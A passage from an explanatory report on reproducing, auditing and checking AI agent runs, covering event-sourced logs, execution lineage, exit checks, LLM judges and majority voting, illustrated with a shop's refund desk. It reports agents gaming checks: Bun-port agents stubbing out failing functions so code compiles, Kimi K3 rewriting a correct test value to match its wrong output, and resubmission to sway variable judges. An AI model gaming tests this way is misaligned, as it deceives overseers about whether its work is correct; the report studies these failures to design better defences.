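Most agent software writes a log alongside its work, so the log may omit something that affected the result. *The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) describes ActiveGraph, a system that avoids this by working from the log itself. ActiveGraph uses event sourcing, an established method in which software stores every change as an event and calculates the current state from those events, just as a bank can calculate an account's balance from its deposits and withdrawals.

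ActiveGraph adds events to the log and never changes or deletes them. Each event has a number, a type, a time, the name of whatever produced it and usually a pointer to the event that triggered it. Small programs called behaviours run when certain events occur and add new events. Their work may include calling a model. For the refund desk, a "request received" event might trigger a behaviour that looks up the order, and the event it adds might trigger another behaviour that calls the model for a decision.

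Stored responses make replay possible:

1. Before calling the model, the software computes a hash of the request, covering the instructions, the messages, the model's name, the tool descriptions and the required output format.
2. It stores the model's response in the log under that hash. It stores tool results in the same way, under the tool's name and a hash of the arguments.
3. During a replay, the behaviours build their requests again. If a request has the same hash as a stored one, the software returns the stored response and makes no new call.

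ActiveGraph has two replay modes. Permissive mode, the default, rebuilds the state from the log and calls the model only when a request's hash is new, for example because someone has edited the instructions. Strict mode reruns the behaviours, compares each new event with the recorded one and stops at the first difference.

Suppose the harness enforces the 14-day limit on damage reports by reading the computer's clock. In September, it calculated that the parcel had arrived four days earlier. In a strict replay in December, it calculates that the parcel arrived more than 90 days ago and sends the case to a clerk, and the replay stops with an error at that event. Permissive mode would not reveal the fault. Nakajima therefore requires behaviours to take the time from the recorded event, and forbids them to generate their own random numbers or to contact outside systems except through the logged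 tools. The software cannot check these rules in advance, so a violation may go unnoticed until somebody runs a strict replay.

Nakajima describes a successful strict replay as proof that the run is reproducible. By this report's definitions it proves less, because the replay uses stored model answers, and Nakajima does not claim that a new run would match. The demonstration's sample task, researching three companies for an investor, produces 671 events from 103 model calls and 48 tool calls. Two runs give identical logs because the package supplies all the responses in advance. Nakajima does not test whether ActiveGraph makes agents more accurate or speeds up reviews.

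Nakajima also does not discuss how to distinguish identical calls that return different results. For example, a refund agent may look up an order before issuing the refund and again afterwards to confirm that the status has changed. Both calls have the same tool name and arguments, and so the same hash. The software needs another way to tell them apart, such as their position in the run.

A stored run can also be used to start a new one. In a fork, the software replays the run up to a chosen event and continues live from there. The reviewer could replay the September refund up to the policy lookup, substitute the new policy and let an available model decide. If the change comes at step 150 of a 200-step run, the shop pays for model calls only from that step on. *AI Agents Do Weird Things (and what to do about it)*, a post by DBOS, which makes software for this, recommends forking for fixing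 faults too, since a developer can retry the failing step without repeating an hour of earlier work.

### Recomputing only what a change affects

Some work stays in use after the run that produced it. Suppose an agent writes a monthly report on damaged goods by listing the refunds, grouping them by cause and drafting a letter to the supplier. A separate step summarises delivery times. If the shop changes the grouping rule, the groups and the letter need to change, but the list and the delivery summary should stay as they are. An agent that rewrites everything may alter parts that people have already checked.

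Rosen and Rosen (2026), in *From Agent Loops to Deterministic Graphs*, propose a method they call execution lineage. Every step declares what it depends on and saves its output. The software then gives the step an identity:

identity = hash(the step's specification, its inputs, the identities of the steps it depends on)

If a step's identity is unchanged, the software reuses the saved output; otherwise, it runs the step again. A new grouping rule changes only the identity of the grouping step and that of the letter, which depends on it. If a reviewer discovers that the shop used the wrong rule, they could use the same links to find every later document that relied on it.

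Rosen and Rosen tested this on a policy memo about expanding a health system's remote appointments. They compared execution lineage with two ordinary agents. Both agents received the old memo and the current source material, and one also received a description of what had changed. The model was GPT-5.2, and each agent did each task three times.

In one task, the change concerned staff recruitment and had no bearing on the memo. Execution lineage left the memo untouched in all three runs. The ordinary agents rewrote it every time. They added irrelevant recruitment material in two of three runs when they weren't given a description of the change, and in all three when they were. Execution lineage used 382 input tokens, compared with about 11,700 for the ordinary agents.

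The other task added a budget limit to the criteria behind the memo. All three systems included the limit in the final memo, but only execution lineage kept the memo fully consistent with the documents behind it. Execution lineage took 74 seconds, compared with 39 and 31 for the ordinary agents.

The first result follows almost directly from the design, since software that reuses a saved memo cannot rewrite it. The ordinary agents lacked the dependency map, and Rosen and Rosen, who both work for the software company ThruWire, acknowledge that an agent that tracked its documents better might narrow the gap. The method also relies on people to declare dependencies correctly. If nobody records that the letter depends on the returns policy, a new policy will leave an outdated letter in place, and its unchanged identity will make it look current.

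### Byte-identical coding runs

Coding agents allow a particularly strict form of re-execution, because most of what they do is edit files and run commands. A coding run is execution-reproducible if it meets two conditions:

- Applying the recorded edits to the version of the code from before the run gives exactly the files that the project later saved.
- Running the recorded commands again in the same folder gives exactly the recorded output, byte for byte.

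The idea comes from reproducible builds, a practice in which anyone can build a byte-for-byte identical copy of a program from its published source code. If the file that users download differs from the one they build themselves, someone may have tampered with the download. If repeating a coding run gives a different result, the result depended on something outside the record, such as an installed package, a network connection or a random number.

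It is easy to check whether a re-run produces byte-identical output, but the check can fail for harmless reasons. A test program that prints "12 tests passed in 0.31 seconds" will probably print a different time on the next run. A written rule can exclude such details from the comparison. Reviewers should re-run the commands on an isolated machine, since a command that deletes files or sends data will do so again.

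A match shows that the recorded edits are enough to produce the code, but not that an agent made them, because a person could write the code first and construct a matching record afterwards. To rule that out, the reviewer needs a record that the code's author could not alter.

### An audit of 44 trading records

Even a complete record can be of little use if a reviewer cannot find what they need in it. Mao, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reliable Before Profitable* with QuantHarness, a system in which agents turn written requests into trading strategies. A model called the Judge reviews each finished strategy. The harness then confirms that the code has not changed since the Judge approved it, and freezes it as the final version.

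The researchers used 30 tasks. In 14 of them, they added a harmless comment to the code after it had been approved. They recorded each of these 14 twice, once with the harness's check on, which blocked the altered code, and once with it off, which let the code through. They recorded each of the other 16 tasks once, with unaltered code, for a total of 44 records.

The auditor was itself a language model, GPT-5.5. It had to find specific evidence in each record, such as the test report and the approved code, and return the location and hash of each item. Software then used this evidence to rerun the tests and determine whether the harness should have frozen the code.

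| What the auditor received | Evidence found | Decisions replayed |
|---|---|---|
| Files with descriptive names, links and an index | 100% | 44 of 44 |
| The same files, numbered and without links or index | 43.2% | 0 of 44 |
| Only the final files | 27.6% | 0 of 44 |

The gap between 44 and 0 overstates the effect of tidy filing. A replay needed 16 or 17 separate items and failed if even one was missing, but the auditor could make at most 12 tool calls for each record. Only the organised files came with a tool that could fetch many items in one call, so an auditor opening items one at a time in the unorganised files would have run out of calls. The unorganised records contained the same evidence, and an auditor with more time might have found it.

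Mao and colleagues did not test human auditors, who usually have more than 12 attempts but also lose patience. An index would probably help them as well. The refund desk could, with little effort, give every record the same layout, with the policy, the photograph and the payment receipt always under the same names.

In this study, "replay" meant re-running the tests on stored market data but taking the Judge's approval from the record instead of asking the Judge to review the code again. The 44 successful replays include 14 cases in which altered code had passed under an approval for something else, and replay faithfully reproduced those cases, including the improper approvals.

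### Storage and privacy

A refund desk needs only a modest amount of space to keep everything. If each of 20,000 monthly refunds comes with a 3-megabyte photograph, the photographs take up 60 gigabytes a month. Long-running agents are more demanding. Nakajima notes that ActiveGraph has to replay a run of a million events in full because it cannot yet start from a saved midpoint.

Privacy is the more difficult limit. A complete record includes the customer's address, photographs of their kitchen and perhaps a remark about a cut thumb. Restricting access protects customers but can slow an investigation. When Anthropic investigated its 2025 faults, its privacy rules kept engineers from reading many of the affected conversations, which made the faults harder to reproduce.

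Customers may also ask the shop to delete their data, which conflicts with a log that software can only add to. The shop can store messages and photographs separately and put only their hashes in the log. After a deletion, the log still shows that a photograph existed and when the agent opened it. But the reviewer can no longer judge the photograph, and a strict replay will fail because the software cannot rebuild the original request. The shop must therefore decide how long customers can dispute a refund and keep the full record at least that long.

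Agents that remember earlier cases complicate deletion further, because details from a customer's message may remain in a summary the agent wrote for itself. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works on agents with lasting memory and found more research on storing and retrieving information than on correcting or removing it.

### Protection against tampering

An administrator can still edit a log file even if software is only allowed to add to it. A common protection is to store in each entry the hash of the previous one. Changing the September payment from €72 to €80 then changes that entry's hash, which no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. Someone who controls the whole log could recompute every later hash, so the shop should regularly send the latest hash to somebody outside its control, such as its auditor.

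The harness should write the record, and the agent should have no tool that can change it. Wang and colleagues found little reporting of tamper-evident records in the works they surveyed. An intact chain of hashes shows only that nobody has changed the entries since the harness wrote them. If a faulty tool reports a payment that never happened, the chain preserves the false report.

### Payments and emails

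A reviewer can safely repeat a calculation, but repeating a payment sends the customer more money. Replay avoids this by returning the stored receipt, while re-execution needs a test version of the payment service. Neither can confirm that the real payment arrived, so the reviewer has to compare the record with the payment service's statement, which would also reveal a retry that paid the customer twice.

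The comparison works only if the two can be matched. Ding and colleagues argue that an agent's outside commitments must remain traceable to whatever authorised them. The shop can do this by including the run number in each payment's reference. If the payment service refuses to process the same reference twice, this also helps prevent duplicate payments when a replay accidentally reaches the live system.

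### Written reasons and actual causes

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a reviewer will naturally read it first. For the €72 refund, the model might write that the customer had changed their mind, so the fee applied. This gives the reviewer a useful claim to check, but nothing in the harness guarantees that the stated reason led to the payment. The model might have kept the fee because an earlier example in its instructions showed a fee being kept, and written a reason that fitted.

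Wang and colleagues draw a related distinction between evidence that supports a conclusion and events that influence it. A false entry in an agent's memory can cause an action without justifying it, and a photograph may fully justify a refund that the agent would have paid without looking at the photograph.

A reviewer can determine whether the evidence supports the payment by comparing the facts in the run record with the policy. Finding out why the agent made the payment takes an experiment. The reviewer could fork the run just before the decision and let the model decide 20 times with the photograph and 20 times without it. If the agent pays the full price equally often in both cases, the photograph probably made little difference, even if the agent mentioned cracks in its written reasoning.

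This experiment needs the model that made the original decision. Once the provider retires that model, the reviewer can test only its successor, which may give the same photograph more or less weight.

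## Accepting results that differ between runs

Run records and replays let a reviewer examine a refund after the shop has paid it. The shop can also set a test before the run starts and hold the payment until the result passes. Two runs may then look things up in a different order, word their emails differently or even reach different decisions, as long as the test is the same for both, because neither result takes effect until it passes.

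### From draft to accepted result

Mandl and colleagues develop this position under the name Controlled Non-Determinism. They divide a step of a process into five parts:

1. The step begins from a controlled starting state, which the organisation has already accepted. For the refund, this is the customer's message, the order record and the current policy.
2. The agent has a free working space, where it may call the model and its tools in any order. Whatever it produces there is a draft.
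3. A projection reduces the draft to the properties that later steps depend on, such as the order number, the amount and whether the grinder is coming back.
4. An exit check compares those properties with conditions that people fixed before the run. The conditions may include tests, business rules, required evidence or a person's approval.
5. A draft that passes becomes the accepted state, from which the next step begins. If it fails, the official record stays as it was.

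People choose the properties in advance so that nobody can look at an odd result and decide afterwards that the odd part doesn't matter.

The projection gives process equivalence a formal definition. If π(*y*) stands for the relevant properties of a result *y*, then two results are process-equivalent when those properties match:

*y* ≡ *y*′ if and only if π(*y*) = π(*y*′)

For the grinder, π(*y*) might be "order 1042, €80, customer keeps the item". Two runs with different apologies have the same π, but a run that pays €72 has a different one.

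Two results can both be acceptable without being equivalent. If the policy allows either a refund or a replacement, one run could choose the refund and another the replacement, and both would pass, although the warehouse has to handle them differently. Mandl and colleagues accept such differences. Their model ensures that any result that takes effect has met the conditions, but it does not ensure that another run would have produced the same result.

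This approach works only if nothing leaves the working space before it has been checked. If the agent emails the customer a promise of €80 and the check then rejects the payment, the customer still has the promise. The harness therefore has to hold such actions back, carry them out on a test copy, or have a way prepared to undo them. Among coding products, GitHub's Copilot cloud agent works on a separate branch and cannot approve or merge its own changes, while Claude Code intercepts individual actions as the agent attempts them.

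A long job can pass through several exit checks in a row. Frequent checks add overhead, but when checks are rare, a failure wastes more work. In *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026) derived a formula for the best interval between checks. In their tests with GPT-6 Astra, the formula correctly predicted the best interval at every level of checking overhead they tried.

### Seven conditions for a bank account number

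Mandl and colleagues' worked example comes from software development. A coding agent has to add a check of international bank account numbers (IBANs) to a payment program. The written requirement is that the program reject an invalid IBAN with error code 422. An agent's change takes effect only if it meets seven conditions.

| Condition | How software checks it |
|---|---|
| The program rejects invalid IBANs with code 422 | acceptance tests written for this requirement |
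| Existing functions still work | the project's regression tests |
| The change adds no outside software library that the organisation has not approved | comparison with the approved list |
| The program's public interface stays the same | comparison of interface descriptions |
| The code has no new warnings of medium or higher severity | a scanner that inspects code without running it |
| The agent has changed only files in the payments folder | list of changed files |
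| The acceptance tests are unchanged | comparison of the test files |

Most of these conditions already exist in a well-run project, so only the acceptance tests are new work.

Mandl and colleagues imagine three runs from the same starting point. In the first, the agent writes the validation itself and meets all seven conditions, so the change takes effect. In the second, it uses an outside library that is not on the approved list, so the check rejects the code, even though it may work perfectly. In the third, the agent structures its code differently from both other runs and meets every condition. This result is process-equivalent to the first run's, so the organisation could have received either one without any difference to the process.

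Neither the requirement nor the tests in the example mention IBANs typed in lowercase, so one version might accept them and another reject them, and both would pass. The definition treats these versions as equivalent because the projection ignores case, but a customer who types "de" instead of "DE" would see a difference. The organisation can refine the requirement and add a condition for future changes, but the check cannot find the omission by itself.

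### Deciding where a check is enough

An exit check covers only what somebody thought to include, so Mandl and colleagues recommend relying on it mainly where checking a result is much easier than producing it. They also consider whether the effect can be undone.

| | Easy to check | Hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible | wide working space, automatic acceptance | acceptance, with sampling or later review |
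| Irreversible | narrow working space, strict check before the effect | human approval, or no language model at run time |

An €80 refund is awkward to recover but easy to check against the order and the policy, so it belongs in the bottom left. An internal summary of the month's complaints is hard to check but easy to correct. An offer of compensation for a cut thumb is hard to check and hard to withdraw, so a person should approve it.

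The proposal is conceptual and untested. Mandl and colleagues have not measured whether it makes accepted results more stable or how much work it adds. They also offer no general method for choosing the properties, which is the step most likely to go wrong.

### The Bun port

A large 2026 project shows how far developers can rely on an exit check in practice, although its author did not use Mandl and colleagues' terms. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes using AI agents to translate Bun, a widely used program for running and building JavaScript software, from the programming language Zig to Rust. The original had about 535,000 lines. He ran about 50 agent workflows over 11 days, with up to 64 copies of Claude working at once, and they added more than a million lines. No person could have reviewed that much code line by line in that time.

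Translation is unusually easy to check because the old program defines the right behaviour. Bun's tests were also written in a third language, TypeScript, so they could run unchanged against the new version. On one Linux system, the suite had about 60,600 tests with 1.39 million assertions. Sumner merged the code after every test had passed on all platforms, with none skipped or deleted, and he confirmed by hand that the tests were running.

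Besides the tests, at least two other agents checked each agent's code for faults, seeing only the changes and none of the writer's reasoning. Sumner read much of the code himself and watched how the agents worked. When he asked them to get the code to compile, they replaced functions that caused errors with empty stand-ins, which would have let the code compile without working. He changed the instructions and had the reviewing agents reject such workarounds.

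More faults surfaced after the merge, which was not itself a release. By 8 July, Bun had counted 19 regressions, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, an instruction ran in the version for developers but Rust left it out of the release version, which broke the live reloading of some web pages. In another, an agent had left a placeholder number in the code, which cut the number of long file names Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000. Real projects exceeded the new limit, though presumably no test used a project that large.

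The team also ran 11 rounds of security review and set up continuous fuzzing, which feeds a program large numbers of generated inputs to find crashes. Fuzzing led to about 15 further fixes.

Nineteen regressions is a small number for a change of this size, and the new version also fixed 128 older bugs. But the count includes only regressions noticed within two months, and Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes Claude. Willison (2026) found an unreleased Bun version number in his copy of Claude Code, which independently supports Sumner's statement that Anthropic's own product already used the new version. The project also ran only once, and a second port might have passed the same tests with different regressions.

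### Tests the agent can change

Bun's tests were older than the port, and the seventh condition in the IBAN example forbids changes to the acceptance tests. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) shows what can happen when an agent is able to change the tests its program must pass. Agents wrote programs that simulate how materials deform, along with their own tests, and the programs were then evaluated with independent checks. In one task, the model Kimi K3 replaced a correct expected value in its tests with a calculation that matched its program's wrong output. Its tests then passed, but the program failed three of the five independent checks.

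An agent can also mislead itself without changing a test. In another task, Kimi K3 misinterpreted a material parameter and used the same misinterpretation in both the program and the tests' expected results. The program passed those tests but failed four of five independent checks. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) calls this a common-mode failure, in which two things built on one interpretation fail on the same inputs. Having another agent write the tests helps only if that agent doesn't pick up the same mistake, for example from the first agent's code.

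At a refund desk, the expected amount should therefore come from the order record and the policy. If an agent decides that the fee applies and then checks its payment against "price minus fee", it will approve its €72 refund even if that decision was wrong.

### Checks that make mistakes

Even an independent check will accept some wrong results and reject some right ones. Suppose 5% of the shop's 20,000 monthly refunds are wrong when they reach the check, and the check accepts 20% of the wrong ones and rejects 5% of the right ones.

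| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong refunds | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Right refunds | 18,050 | 950 | 19,000 |
| Total | 18,250 | 1,750 | 20,000 |

Of the accepted refunds, 200 in 18,250 are wrong, or about 1.1%. In general, if *w* is the share of results that are wrong, *m* the share of those that the check misses, and *r* the share of right results that it rejects, then

wrong share of accepted results = *wm* / (*wm* + (1 − *w*)(1 − *r*))

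The check has cut the error rate among accepted refunds from 5% to 1.1%, but more than half of the refunds it rejects are correct. A clerk who sees mostly false alarms may start approving rejected refunds without reviewing them carefully. The result also depends on the agent's initial error rate. For a kind of request where half the refunds are wrong, the same check would leave about 17% of the accepted ones wrong.

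Retries can undo much of the benefit of a check. Suppose the agent always gets one particular request wrong, and the harness lets it try up to five times. If the check has an independent 20% chance of missing each wrong attempt, the chance that it accepts one is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. With a limit of two attempts, it would be 36%.

How much this matters overall depends on how errors are spread across tasks. Iyengar (2026) derives a formula for this in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*. If every task is equally hard, further attempts make it more likely that the check accepts something, but the share of accepted results that are right stays the same, which would be 98.9% in the shop's case. But if the agent always fails on 5% of requests and always succeeds on the rest, five attempts raise the share of accepted refunds that are wrong from 1.1% to about 3.4%.

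Real tasks are closer to the uneven case. On one set of 128 mathematics problems, Llama-3-8B had an average success rate of 27% per attempt. If the problems had all been equally hard, ten attempts at each would have solved 96% of them at least once. Iyengar puts the actual figure at 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the problems. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) found the expected result in programming tasks, where the easy tasks passed within a few attempts, the hard ones remained, and the rate of false passes rose with the number of attempts.

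The 67% also holds only if the check errs at random each time. A fixed test that misses a fault will miss it on every attempt, so an agent that keeps making the same mistake passes on the first attempt or not at all. An agent whose attempts vary has more chances to make a mistake the test misses. Either way, the shop should limit retries and refer the refund to a clerk when they run out.

### Agreement between runs

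When no good test exists, the shop could run the agent three times and take the majority answer. If each run is right 90% of the time and the errors are independent, the majority is right about 97% of the time (0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1). If the three runs always make the same errors, the majority is still right only 90% of the time, and the shop pays for two extra runs without gaining accuracy.

Repeated runs of one model tend to make the same errors. In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) had 28 models accept or reject claims, mathematical solutions, programs and answers whose correctness was known. Each model judged every item several times. Between runs of the same model, the median correlation of errors was 1.00 and the mean was 0.84. Taking the majority verdict of three runs reduced the researchers' measure of loss by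 only 0.001. Errors were less correlated between open models from different families, but the correlation was still about 0.6.

Adding voters does not remove shared errors. In a simplified version of Li and Hai's model, where each voter is right with probability *p* and every pair has correlation *ρ*, the error rate of an infinitely large majority is

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(*p*) / √*ρ*)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With *p* = 0.9 and *ρ* = 0.6, this comes to about 5%. Three truly independent runs, with an error rate under 3%, would beat any number of voters that are this alike.

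A majority vote among models can do worse than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority answer of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the models that were wrong usually picked the same wrong option. Better models may not solve this, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models made more similar errors.

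Disagreement between runs is more informative than agreement. If the policy permits only one amount and three runs produce two different amounts, at least one run is wrong, and the shop can send the case to a clerk. Li and Hai also show that the number of votes required should depend on the cost of each kind of mistake. Choosing that number by cost, while still treating errors as independent, gave about four-fifths of the total improvement over a simple majority. A shop that finds wrong payments more expensive than delays should pay only when all three runs agree, although it will still pay wrongly when all three make the same mistake.

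### Language models as judges

Some conditions need judgement, such as whether a reply to a customer promises more than the policy allows. Organisations increasingly give such checks to another language model, called a judge. The exit check may then also vary between runs, and Mandl and colleagues do not settle when such a check is still reliable.

In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) measured how repeatable a judge's verdicts are by having GPT-4.1 compare the same pairs of answers to 500 prompts more than once, with a fixed model version and a temperature of zero. Between runs, the overall score moved by about one point out of 100, but the verdict (a win for either answer, or a tie) changed on 21.2% of prompts. Changes in the two directions largely cancelled out in the overall score. Verdicts changed most often in close calls, on 43% of prompts that another run had scored as an exact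 tie, compared with about 5% of those with a clear winner.

A shop that uses a judge to compare two versions of its instructions can accept verdicts that differ between runs, because it needs only the overall score. The individual verdicts matter if the judge decides whether to issue each refund.

Other judges were more consistent. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran four of them ten times at temperature zero, and the share of verdicts that flipped ranged from 0.13%, for Claude Haiku 4.5 on one benchmark, to 9.7%. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 judged whether agents that had left a review unfinished had admitted it. It judged each of 774 cases eight times, and all eight verdicts matched in 91% of them. These studies asked different questions and counted changes differently, so their figures can't be used to rank the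 judges, but the figures vary enough that a shop should measure its own judge's consistency.

A judge whose verdicts rarely change between runs may still judge poorly. When Yorke asked GPT-4.1 for a verdict without reasoning and dropped some other instructions, reruns changed only 5.6% of verdicts. But the share of ties rose from 18.5% to 43.5%, so the verdicts became more repeatable partly because more of them were ties. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) treats instability as one of four separate problems with judges, alongside bias (such as favouring whichever answer comes first), sensitivity to the wording of the instructions, and disagreement between models.

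Judges also share errors with the agents they check. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested models on questions about medical images and found that they were more likely to accept a wrong answer if they had produced it themselves, even when they were not told who had written it. Adding judges does not necessarily help. In one set of mathematics problems, Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of eight judges. A majority vote makes accepted results less reliable if it multiplies false acceptances by a larger factor than correct ones. Iyengar found that this happened on those problems but not on a set of science questions.

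If a judge's verdicts vary between runs, an agent can get a result accepted by resubmitting it unchanged. A judge that accepts a borderline refund 40% of the time has a 78% chance of accepting it at least once in three submissions. The harness can prevent this by keeping the first verdict on any unchanged result. The shop can also test the judge on refunds with known answers, including some that are deliberately wrong, to measure how many of the wrong ones it misses.

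### When the steps matter

One good argument against judging work only by its result is that this can miss unequal treatment, because each case is checked separately. If a lender's rules leave some discretion, one run might refuse an applicant a loan while another approves one for an applicant with the same income and debts, and both decisions would pass the check.

The law may also give people a right to a particular step. If an official must read a medical report before refusing a disability benefit, refusing without reading it is a breach even if the report would not have changed the decision. A check of the decision alone would miss the breach.

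In safety work, a skipped step often leaves no trace in the result. A technician who repairs a machine without first locking off its power usually ends up with the same repaired machine. Inspecting a thousand such machines would not reveal the skipped step, which would go unnoticed until somebody switched a machine on during a repair.

Exit checks can address part of this objection. They can require evidence that the agent took a step, such as a record that it opened the report before deciding. If missing a step could do harm before the run ends, a gate can enforce that step during the run. The required steps then happen on every run, and the agent can still vary the others.

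It is harder to check how the agent used the evidence. A record can establish that the model received the report, but not that the report affected the decision. To establish equal treatment, the lender would have to compare many decisions, or tighten its rules until similar applicants can only get the same answer, which leaves the agent little to decide. A refusal may also be hard to reverse, since the applicant may have lost the house by the time anyone reviews the case. On the grid Mandl and colleagues propose, the loan decision belongs with a person or fixed rules.
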